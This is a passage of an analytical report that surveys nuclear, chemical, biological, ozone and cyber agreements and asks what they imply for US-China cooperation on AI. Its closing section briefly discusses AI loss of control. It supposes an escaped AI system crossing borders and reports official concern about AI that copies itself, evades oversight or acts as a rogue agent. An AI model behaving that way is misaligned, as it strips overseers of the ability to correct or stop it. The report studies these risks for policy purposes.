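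The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846. Inspectors watched the destruction and lived for thirteen years beside one missile plant in each country. American inspectors could X-ray large containers leaving the Soviet plant to tell banned missiles from similar-looking permitted ones. The parties chose to count and destroy missiles, which inspectors could easily see, but they could dismantle and reuse the warheads.

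Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, so when the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, inspectors had no right to check. Russia denied the charge and made accusations of its own. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019, and American officials also complained that China, which the treaty did not bind, had built up missiles of the same kind. The withdrawal came five years after the public accusation, a much longer delay than the four-round lag in the earlier calculation.

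The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992, allowed its members, eventually 34 of them, to fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory and take photographs, but it did not limit weapons. Bucknall and colleagues explain how the treaty prevented members from abusing the flights to spy. The observed country could inspect the aircraft beforehand to confirm that it carried only agreed sensors of limited resolution, or could supply the aircraft itself. Members flew more than 1,500 missions. The United States left in November 2020 over Russian restrictions on some routes, and Russia left a year later. The treaty remained in force among the other members but no longer covered the two largest nuclear arsenals.

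### New START and its expiry

New START, in force from February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed launchers each, and to 800 launchers in total, deployed or not. Negotiators counted spare launchers so that neither side could quickly expand its deployed force. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, ten of them at short notice at operational bases. On these visits, inspectors chose a single missile and counted its warheads, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

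For nine years, the United States and Russia used almost all the inspections New START allowed. Both used their full 18 in 2011, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. The Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* reports that by early 2021 they had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 21,727 notifications of movements and other activities. The full allowance of 18 a year each comes to 324 inspections over nine years.

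The treaty then weakened in stages. Inspections stopped in April 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation. According to The Republic, he said he could not admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. Russia stopped sending data, and the United States did the same. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* reports that Washington offered talks on a successor "without preconditions" later that year and Russia declined.

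Yet the State Department found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits after the suspension, though it thought Russia "may have exceeded" the warhead limit by a small number during 2024. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that the department reached this judgement using only satellites and other intelligence. This is some evidence that a limit can hold for a while without inspectors, at least between states with decades of experience monitoring each other's arsenals.

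Putin offered in September 2025 to keep New START's limits for another year, without verification. Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but apparently never replied formally. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and on the same day Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" (Arms Control Association, *The End of New START and What's Next?*, 2026). For the first time since 1972, the United States and Russia have no binding limit on their strategic weapons.

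Little has replaced New START, the treaty with verified limits that Washington and Moscow signed in 2010. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that no dialogue was under way and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals. In September, Peskov said that talks should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026). Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. However, they set no timetable and planned no arms control talks, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from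 unprecedented summit* (2026).

### Which agreements lasted?

The nuclear cases only partly support the explanations that writers on arms control often give for its successes: few parties, rough parity between them, objects that inspectors can count, or a recent scare.

| Agreement | Rough parity? | Countable objects? | Parties | Recent scare? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | No | Partly | All UN members | Hiroshima | Never adopted |
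| Hotline | No | None needed | 2 | Cuba, 1962 | Still exists after 63 years |
| Incidents at Sea | No | None needed | 2 | Collisions | Formally in force after 54 years |
| INF | Overall, but not in the banned missiles | Yes | 2, later also Soviet successor states | Missile crisis of 1983 | 31 years in force |
| Open Skies | Not needed | Flights and sensors | 34 | No | Both main powers left within 20 years |
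| New START | Yes | Yes | 2 | No | 15 years, the last three under suspension |

Parity and countable objects seem to make limits possible, but they have not made those limits last. The two most durable agreements had neither. In 1963 the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, and the hotline did not depend on the nuclear balance because it did not affect it. These agreements probably lasted because they demanded so little of either side that a government had no reason to leave, as it may when a cap limits its weapons.

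An agreement among few states is easier to reach, but it becomes harder to keep or replace once the weapons of a state outside it begin to matter. China's missiles gave Washington a reason to leave the INF Treaty, and China's absence is now an obstacle to replacing New START. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. China has little reason to accept a limit that would freeze it so far behind. A scare can prompt leaders to start talking, but officials have forgotten most scares by the time a treaty comes up for renewal.

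### Did the agreements cause the restraint?

Sceptics think arms control gets credit that belongs to diplomacy in general. The strategist Colin Gray argued in the early 1990s that states can agree to limit weapons only when their relations are good enough to make the limits unnecessary. The record of deep agreements largely supports his argument. The INF Treaty came after Gorbachev had begun to change Soviet foreign policy, Open Skies after the Cold War, and New START during a "reset" of relations with Moscow. All three failed when relations worsened, and Russia tied New START to the war in Ukraine. Earlier, the US Senate never ratified the SALT II treaty on strategic weapons after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

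Rivals have also reached agreements at bad moments. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline within a year of nearly going to war. Their navies signed an agreement on preventing incidents at sea in the same month that the United States mined the North Vietnamese harbour of Haiphong, which Soviet ships used. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study of such cases by the American research organisation CNA, includes the understanding that Washington and Moscow reached between 1964 and 1966 on nuclear sharing within NATO. Moscow feared any step that might bring West Germany closer to a bomb. The understanding opened the way to the Non-Proliferation Treaty while the United States was escalating the war in Vietnam. Both superpowers wanted to limit the number of nuclear states, and neither had to give up any weapons.

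CNA also describes the halt in nuclear testing that the two sides began in 1958 without an agreed way to verify it. Talks on a permanent ban stalled over technical doubts, pressure at home to resume testing and a contest for public opinion, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. Overall, the record mostly supports the sceptics on deep limits, though they are mostly wrong about communication channels, rules of conduct and deals that bind third parties.

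New START's expiry offers a rough test of whether treaties restrain anyone. If the treaty was holding back the United States and Russia, their arsenals should now grow. In July 2026 Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, acknowledged that the United States had announced no increase in warheads, but said it had confirmed it was ready to load reserve warheads and convert aircraft, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Гатилов* (2026). It is too early to take comfort from this. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could arm its bombers within days or weeks, but would need many months to add warheads to submarines and several years to reload empty missile silos. If both countries loaded everything they could, their deployed arsenals could nearly double.

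The same organisation doubts that governments can still keep arms control separate from their other disputes, as Washington and Moscow tried to do for decades. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, rejects that separation outright, and China suspended strategic talks in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions. Talks on AI between the same governments would be vulnerable to similar pressure.

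### What carries over to AI

Recent writers on AI have mostly drawn on the middle of this record. Bucknall and colleagues treat the locks as a precedent for sharing safety techniques with a rival, such as a method that reliably stops an AI system from copying or improving itself without human approval. They would share a technique only if doing so reduced the danger overall and revealed nothing sensitive. This condition is strict because many safety techniques resemble the later locks more than the early ones, in that engineers cannot fully explain them without explaining the model.

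In a 2023 report that drew on nuclear verification, Mauricio Baker was cautiously hopeful about checks on AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips. He thought they could become about as manageable as nuclear checks were if governments prepared early by developing ways to inspect hardware without exposing private data. The Joint Verification Experiment supports his case for preparation. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. The yearly naval meetings are probably the best precedent for that, and a better one than a hotline used only in emergencies.

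The comparison with AI is weakest for limits. Governments owned every warhead they counted. When Reagan promised to destroy a class of missiles, he needed the Senate's consent, but he did not need to persuade a company to destroy its main product. A president who promised to hold back an AI model would have to compel the private firm that built it, along with its investors and customers, and a later court or Congress could undo the order. Nuclear limits also barely disrupted civilian life, since services such as hospitals did not depend on intermediate-range missiles.

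Copying is an even harder problem. Once inspectors have watched a missile being cut in half, replacing it takes a factory and several years, but a developer can delete a model in front of witnesses and keep a copy on a pocket-sized drive. Under New START, a side that decided to exceed the treaty's limits had to bring submarines into port one after another, where satellites could see them, while a government that had secretly kept a banned model could use it the same day. Chips and data centres are more like launchers in that inspectors can count them, but a launcher has only one purpose, and an inspector who counts a data centre's chips still does not know what they are computing.

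## What do agreements on other technologies show?

Reactors, chemical plants and space rockets have both civilian and military uses. States have limited the military use of some of these technologies but failed to limit others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) attribute much of the difference to two properties of the technology. They tested the idea on 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, from early firearms to cyber weapons.

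One property is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the military and civilian versions look like, whether engineers develop them in the same way, where states deploy them, and how fast an owner could convert one into the other. A battleship between the wars had heavy guns and armour that no cargo ship carried, whereas an enrichment plant can make reactor fuel and bomb fuel with the same machines.

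The other property is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Nuclear technology has low integration because it is used for a few important jobs in a few isolated places, while aircraft and lorries have high integration.

When military and civilian uses of a technology look alike, states need closer inspection to catch cheating. When a technology is widely used, inspectors who come to check one thing see many others, which makes transparency a greater risk to security. States can usually cope with one of these problems. If the uses look different, satellites and spies may be enough. If the uses look alike but the technology is kept apart from everything else, a government can let inspectors in without exposing much. But a technology with both problems falls into what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", where the need for inspectors and the risk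 of admitting them are both greatest.

Rockets show how a technology can become easier to control. When the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles in 1964, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. American negotiators therefore wanted to inspect both, but the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s both countries kept their missiles in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the first limits on long-range missiles followed.

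Limits on space weapons became harder to agree on as harmless and dangerous spacecraft became harder to tell apart. In 1967, states banned nuclear weapons in orbit without inspections because the few satellites of the time were easy to distinguish. Later spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair it or wreck it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans could find no way to prove the Shuttle was harmless. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections might disclose too much about American military and civilian space systems. Two more rounds of talks failed in the 1980s, although the same governments agreed to intrusive inspections of missiles in 1987.

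Some technologies changed position over time, so Vaynman and Volpe count 29 episodes. They judge that 23 strongly support their theory, one supports it moderately and five neither support nor contradict it. Of the five episodes in the dead zone, only biological weapons produced a treaty, and it has no inspections. The record is less conclusive than it looks, because Vaynman and Volpe graded the episodes themselves and some failures have more ordinary explanations, such as that few governments ever wanted to limit motor vehicles.

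### Where AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone and call the obstacles to controlling it "insurmountable". They expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones, because any differences will be deep in the code. A government that let a rival study that code might also reveal how its other weapons and commercial products work.

Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* accepts this for AI in general but disputes it for the development of superintelligence. Training such a system would probably take the largest data centres, which satellites can see and which differ from most civilian computing. No army or economy can depend on a system that nobody has built. This last point is weak, because inspectors would have to visit data centres that already exist and serve other customers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that some AI chips may sit in sensitive military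 facilities.

Katzke and Futerman propose keeping the largest training clusters separate from the machines that run AI for the armed forces. The history of rockets gives this some support. The superpowers put missiles in silos to protect them, but this also made limits easier to check. Governments could separate their data centres deliberately, but they would have to do so before the two uses had become integrated. Katzke and Futerman also concede that spreading training over many sites, or finding more efficient methods, would make control harder.

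Another option would be to limit only military AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) proposes doing this with compute limits, on the hypothesis that computing power tracks danger more closely in military systems than in general-purpose AI. Gupta and Reddie (2026) give reasons to doubt this in *The LLM Mirage*. They argue that an adversary can build AI for weapons from specialised data, efficient algorithms and widely available hardware. A cap on compute would do little to restrict a small model that guides a drone. Inspectors would also have to work out which chips were doing military work, and AI makes military and civilian uses hard to distinguish.

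### Counting nuclear material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 allows five states to keep nuclear weapons. The other members promise never to acquire them, and in return may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that these members do not divert civilian material to bombs.

Its inspectors work rather like auditors. The operator of a plant lists all its nuclear material by type, quantity, form and location. Inspectors check the list against their own measurements and calculate:

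missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 100 and ships 150, it should have 450 left. If inspectors find 447, the missing 3 kilograms may be a measurement error or a theft. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a first bomb, so a small plant is fairly easy to audit. At a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year, a 1 per cent error is 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs.

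The IAEA's analysts therefore compare what a state declares with what inspectors find and with outside evidence such as trade data, scientific papers and news reports (Krawec 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). A state that lies has to keep its declarations consistent with all of this evidence.

This method caught North Korea cheating in 1992, when inspectors' samples showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. But North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside its inspected sites, and inspectors uncovered it only after the Gulf War of 1991. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. Joining is voluntary, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that the most worrying states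 can therefore decline the most intrusive inspections.

Iran's case shows that working inspections cannot by themselves keep governments in an agreement. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how an exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002 and IAEA inspectors then confirmed violations. The agency cannot punish violators, so it reported Iran to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran accepted limits and closer monitoring in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left that deal in 2018, while inspectors were still confirming Iran's compliance, and Iran later reduced its compliance. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, after which Iran restricted the inspectors' access.

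Even so, only nine states have nuclear weapons today. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might have them within about a decade. American security guarantees to allies explain part of the difference, and inspections probably do too.

States accepted IAEA inspections largely because nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe found that West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use the inspectors to steal secrets from their nuclear industry, but mentioned no risk to their armed forces or the rest of their economy. The officials also saw that inspections would show Moscow that they were not building a bomb. An American company that opened a large AI data centre to Chinese inspectors would have little reason to expect that any stolen secrets would concern only one industry.

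The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a weaker precedent for restraint between rivals than people often assume, because it let the superpowers keep their nuclear weapons. A similar bargain between the United States and China might keep dangerous AI from third countries and criminals, but it would not slow the race between the two.

### Chemical plants and biological laboratories

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, makes no exception for great powers. All 193 members have given up chemical weapons. The treaty sorts chemicals into lists by how useful they are for weapons and how much industry needs them. Companies that make or use listed chemicals above set amounts report them, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit their plants. The host can cover equipment or restrict access to protect secrets, as long as it shows in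 another way that it is complying.

Chemical companies helped to make this system work. They pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets, as Vaynman and Volpe note, but many supported the treaty. Three years after it came into force, members had to stop trading certain chemicals with countries outside it. American firms stood to lose exports if the United States stayed out, so they lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty in 1997.

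By July 2023 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed every stockpile they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. The remaining problem is weapons that members don't declare. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up some 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Investigators from the OPCW, which oversees the convention, later concluded that the Syrian air force had kept using sarin and chlorine, and members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have links to the weapons programme, about four times as many as Syria had declared. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017. The next year Britain accused it of poisoning a former spy in Salisbury with a nerve agent, which Russia denies.

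A treaty can grant a strong inspection power that goes unused for decades. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection almost anywhere in another member's territory, but no government has ever done so. A government that did would risk embarrassment if inspectors found nothing, and might face a demand to inspect its own sites in return.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then greatly expanded its secret biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people under cover of a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat.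 Western governments learned the scale of the programme only from scientists who defected, starting in 1989.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated from 1995 to 2001 over a protocol to add declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that visits would not catch a determined cheat but would expose companies' secrets and American defensive research. Both objections have some force. A small laboratory can grow a dangerous organism and clean up within days, and a drug company may lose a valuable product if a competitor learns how it is made.

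Vaynman and Volpe's theory does not fully explain why the chemical weapons treaty has inspectors and the biological weapons treaty does not. For recent decades, they rate the two technologies the same: military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, armies make little use of the technology, and the economy uses it widely. Yet they put biology in the dead zone and chemistry outside it, so something other than these ratings must account for the difference.

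Quantity is a likely reason that chemical weapons are subject to treaty inspections and biological weapons are not. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, which means large plants, tanks and deliveries, but it can regrow a biological weapon from a single vial. The chemical industry also had a financial reason to back the chemical weapons treaty, while drug companies had no such reason to back the biological one. Training a frontier AI model takes a vast amount of hardware, like producing nerve agent by the tonne, but a finished model is easy to copy, like the contents of the vial. Inspectors would therefore do better to concentrate on training. However, the leading armies saw little use for chemical weapons by the 1990s, and few armies think that about AI.

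### Trade, money and substitutes

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Every UN member has joined, and members have eliminated about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals that the treaty covers. However, the treaty did not have to overcome military rivalry.

Governments combined several incentives to phase out CFCs and other ozone-depleting chemicals under the Montreal Protocol. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers. Developing countries got an extra ten years to comply and, from 1991, money from a fund that has since paid out more than $4 billion. The ban also created a market for substitutes, which DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, was already developing.

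The Montreal Protocol has no corps of inspectors, but scientists can detect some violations by measuring gases in the atmosphere, without entering a factory. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had started to rise several years earlier. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities tightened enforcement, and emissions fell again.

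The Montreal Protocol accommodated military needs more easily than a treaty on AI would. Many aircraft, ships and tanks carried halons, fire-fighting gases that damage the ozone layer. The protocol ended the production of new halons but let owners keep using and recycling existing stocks, so armed forces could rely on these while engineers looked for replacements.

Members can also tighten the phase-out of a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote, without writing a new treaty. A similar procedure could help rules on AI keep up with the technology. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods, requires consensus. Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has blocked updates to its lists.

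Trade measures and funds could work for AI too, since chips are valuable and few countries make the best ones. But AI lacks equally good substitutes. A refrigerator with a different coolant keeps food just as cold, whereas a government that gives up a more capable AI model is left with a less capable one. If safer methods performed equally well, developers would need much less persuading to adopt them.

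### A rule against one kind of hacking

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states that cannot limit a technology in the dead zone might instead agree on how to use it. However, the victim of a violation can respond only after the damage is done. The United States and China tried this approach in September 2015, when Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking to help its companies, or knowingly support such theft. The agreement did not rule out spying for military or political purposes, and it did not limit hacking tools.

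The deal followed American pressure on China. In 2014 American prosecutors had charged five Chinese officers with hacking into companies, and in the weeks before Xi's visit American officials signalled that they were preparing sanctions. The two governments also set up regular talks on cybercrime and a hotline for urgent cases.

In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that intrusions by 72 groups it suspected of working from China had dropped by about 90 per cent in two years. However, the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye also pointed to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and to the American charges. Some of the hackers may have become harder to detect. The agreement probably reinforced a change that Xi already wanted for his own reasons.

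The 2015 commitment did not last. In 2018 the US Trade Representative accused China of continuing to steal commercial secrets, and that December American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign that officials described as a breach of the commitment. China denied the accusations. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so the United States had less to offer China for complying, and China had less to lose if it didn't.

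This agreement is the closest precedent for the rules on AI that Washington and Beijing have discussed, because it involved the same two rivals and a technology that neither could inspect. It had two advantages that most of those rules lack: private security companies could watch for violations on their customers' networks, and American officials had a specific penalty ready. No outside company could check a promise to keep humans involved in military decisions, because none can see into either army's command system, and no specific penalty is ready if the promise is broken.

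### Copying these institutions for AI

Since 2023, officials, company leaders and scholars have proposed many international bodies for AI. The literature review *International AI Institutions* sorts the proposals into seven models, from scientific panels to agencies that enforce restrictions. The most familiar proposal is "an IAEA for AI".

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) sets out a detailed proposal for an International AI Agency. The agency would do the IAEA's three main jobs for AI: setting safety standards, monitoring whether states and companies follow them, and helping members to share the benefits. It would grow in stages, starting with government AI institutes testing models and agreeing on methods, and ending with audits of data centres. Belfield notes that the IAEA also began modestly, with rules that covered only research reactors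 and small power reactors.

The main objection is that an AI inspector would have nothing to measure. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that AI capabilities have no equivalent to the centrifuges that IAEA inspectors can count or the uranium traces they can detect. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) adds that centrifuges making weapons-grade uranium release particles that inspectors can detect some distance away, and that AI has no obvious counterpart. Belfield replies that this objection confuses the finished model with the process of making it. Training a frontier model takes expensive chips and a lot of electricity, which inspectors can monitor.

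The reply works only while dangerous models need huge training runs, and Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms would weaken his case. The equipment for detailed checks is also not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 ways to monitor or control AI through its hardware and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. Chips that could meter their own computing would take 18 months to four years to develop, according to an estimate cited in the paper, and another four years to spread widely enough. If AI keeps advancing at its present speed, an agency that starts work on that schedule may be inspecting for the wrong thing.

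Belfield would back the agency with a Secure Chips Agreement, which he calls an NPT for AI. Only countries with certified safety rules could import the most advanced chips. The supply chain is well suited to this because it has so few suppliers. By his count, many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while 6 to 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list. An obvious objection is that the agreement would be a cartel of the leading countries, as critics have long said of the nuclear regime. Belfield answers that compliant states would gain access to chips they could not otherwise buy. That might persuade a country with no chip industry, but it is much less likely to persuade China, which already faces American restrictions and is building its own industry to escape them.

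In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a rival design based on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) leaves governments to supervise their own airlines and checks whether they do it properly. An AI organisation would certify countries in a similar way. Foreign inspectors would not need to enter companies' data centres, which avoids much of the risk of exposing sensitive information. But a government could pass the audit with excellent rules for companies and still run a secret project of its own. Under the proposal, members would refuse AI-related trade with uncertified countries, which would give governments a reason to write good rules but would not help anyone find a secret project.

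*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes much further, proposing a treaty that would limit training by the amount of compute, with its own technical body to monitor smaller runs. Monitoring would start at 10²² operations, which 16 advanced chips could perform in about a week. Belfield puts the training of GPT-4, a 2023 model, at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 2,000 times as many. The threshold is low partly to deal with better algorithms, since inspectors who follow medium-sized runs can see how fast methods are improving. The rule would also be easier to check than a limit on military AI alone, because inspectors would not have to separate military from civilian uses. However, it would also restrict much ordinary commercial AI.

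Other proposals call for joint research. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes the "Island" model of Ian Hogarth, the first head of Britain's AI safety institute, in which a joint laboratory would study superintelligence in a highly secure facility. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has supported a similar "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. CERN's scientists publish their results, but a joint AI laboratory would give each rival access to the other's best ideas. The idea is more plausible among allies, because high security could keep out only outsiders.

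Governments could also copy a much smaller arrangement. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, states including the Soviet Union signed a convention that requires them to report nuclear accidents that might affect other countries. A companion convention covers requests for help. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites these agreements as models for AI, along with the World Health Organization's rules on reporting epidemics. Reporting accidents reveals little and does not require rivals to stop competing. However, a government may prefer to hide an accident until others notice. Swedish monitors picked up Chernobyl's radiation before Moscow announced the accident, but no detector would pick up an AI system failing inside a closed laboratory.

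Supporters of a new body also disagree about who should run it. OpenAI backed one led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) want the UN to start building the agency, so that a few companies or powerful states do not decide alone. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a third plan, in which the UN would convene the agency and the United States and China would negotiate its start by 2028. China made a formal proposal in July 2025, the first from a major power according to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law. Each government will presumably prefer the version in which it writes the rules, as Fearon's model of bargaining suggests.

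Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, doubts that any single agency could cover such different problems for such a divided membership. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and found that many advise against copying any one institution whole. She also reports a common objection to the analogy, more political than technical, that governments agreed after Hiroshima that the danger was real but do not agree about AI. Belfield answers that the leading states already accept that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing models will supply better evidence. Official statements support his first point, but governments that agree a technology is dangerous may conclude that they need to acquire it before their rivals do.

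Krawec sets aside the argument about institutions and considers 24 of the IAEA's tools individually, discussing three in detail. Researchers could build a public database of AI developments now, without anyone's permission. Companies could extend their voluntary reports on new models fairly soon. A full inventory of the hardware in each data centre would come closest to nuclear accounting, but she rates it least feasible because it needs an authority with the power to demand it. The tools available today therefore mostly provide information that companies and governments are willing to disclose.

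The table compares the agreements on which these proposals draw.

| Regime | Parties | Can uses be told apart? | Verification | Industry's role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | About 190 states, five of which may keep nuclear weapons | Hardly, until a late stage | IAEA inspectors audit civilian material | Operators keep accounts and admit inspectors | Nine nuclear-armed states; cheating in Iraq, North Korea and Iran |
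| Chemical Weapons Convention | 193 | Hardly, but weapons need large quantities | Declarations and plant inspections | Largely supportive, partly to protect exports | Declared stockpiles destroyed; Syria kept and used weapons |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nearly 190 | Hardly | None; draft protocol rejected in 2001 | Drug companies feared for trade secrets | Large secret Soviet programme |
| Montreal Protocol | All UN members | Not needed, as it limits production for any use | National reports and air measurements | Producers had substitutes to sell | About 99 per cent of covered ozone-depleting chemicals eliminated |
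| US-China cyber commitment of 2015 | 2 | Only by what the hackers steal and for whom | None agreed; security companies watch networks | Victims and monitors | Intrusions fell, partly beforehand; US accusations of breach from 2018 |

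## Which AI problems do rivals share, and which can they safely work on together?

The 2015 hacking commitment covered one practice that China was willing to reduce for a while. An agreement on AI also needs a problem that both sides want to reduce. The main candidates are attacks by criminals and terrorists, loss of control, accidents that look like attacks, AI in nuclear decisions, and the theft of AI models. But working together on a shared problem may still be dangerous for rivals. For example, if two governments that both fear a man-made epidemic studied the danger together, they could teach each other how to cause one.

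### Criminals and terrorists

A gang with a capable AI model could shut down a hospital or a power grid in the United States or China. Neither government can arrest every attacker abroad or recall a model that a company in the other country has published. Bessent said in May 2026 that talks with China would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors (Quartz, 2026). On the Chinese side, *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026) lists AI's help for terrorists among the dangers that no country can handle alone.

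The two sides' interests match more closely in biology than in hacking. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* explains that software for designing new medicines can also help someone make a virus more contagious. Nobody can reliably confine a contagious disease to one country, but hackers can choose their victims, so a government may be tempted to leave them alone as long as they attack only its rivals.

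The two sides also disagree about who counts as a non-state actor. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the English and Chinese texts of a joint statement on AI misuse that Chinese and Western scientists signed in London in April 2026. The English term covers individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental bodies that are able and willing to misuse AI, while the Chinese term covers those who act without government authorisation. A private company that hacks under a government contract therefore fits only the English definition. This is a current dispute, because in March 2025 American prosecutors charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese company, with hacking for Chinese security agencies.

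"Misuse" is just as ambiguous. At talks on AI with Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024, American officials raised the misuse of AI "including by China", Ward and Grant reported for Reuters.

### Loss of control and accidents

An escaped AI system could cross borders, so the United States and China each have reason to care how careful the other's laboratories are. In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi said that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The quotation comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American research institute that campaigns against building superintelligence. MIRI was looking for encouraging statements, so its collection shows that Chinese leaders raise the subject but not what they would give up for it. Outside official speeches, Zheng Nanning, a scientist who had briefed China's Politburo on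 AI, warned in 2025 that AI able to improve itself could escape control, according to aisafetychina's newsletter *Special Edition*.

American officials have moved in the other direction. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim et al., 2025) found that American documents up to 2024 gave far more attention than Chinese ones to AI that copies itself or evades oversight. Trump's administration then largely dropped the word "safety". Vice President JD Vance said that "the AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety". The subject returned in 2026 as a security problem. After a summer of incidents with rogue AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), Washington planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with Xi, according to The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*.

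Three American researchers who visited Shanghai and Beijing that April wrote in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* that they had found a basis for structured talks on loss of control. Participants will have to clarify their terms, because Chinese has one common word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. "Controllable" AI may mean a system that engineers can switch off or a chatbot that will not produce text the Communist Party forbids.

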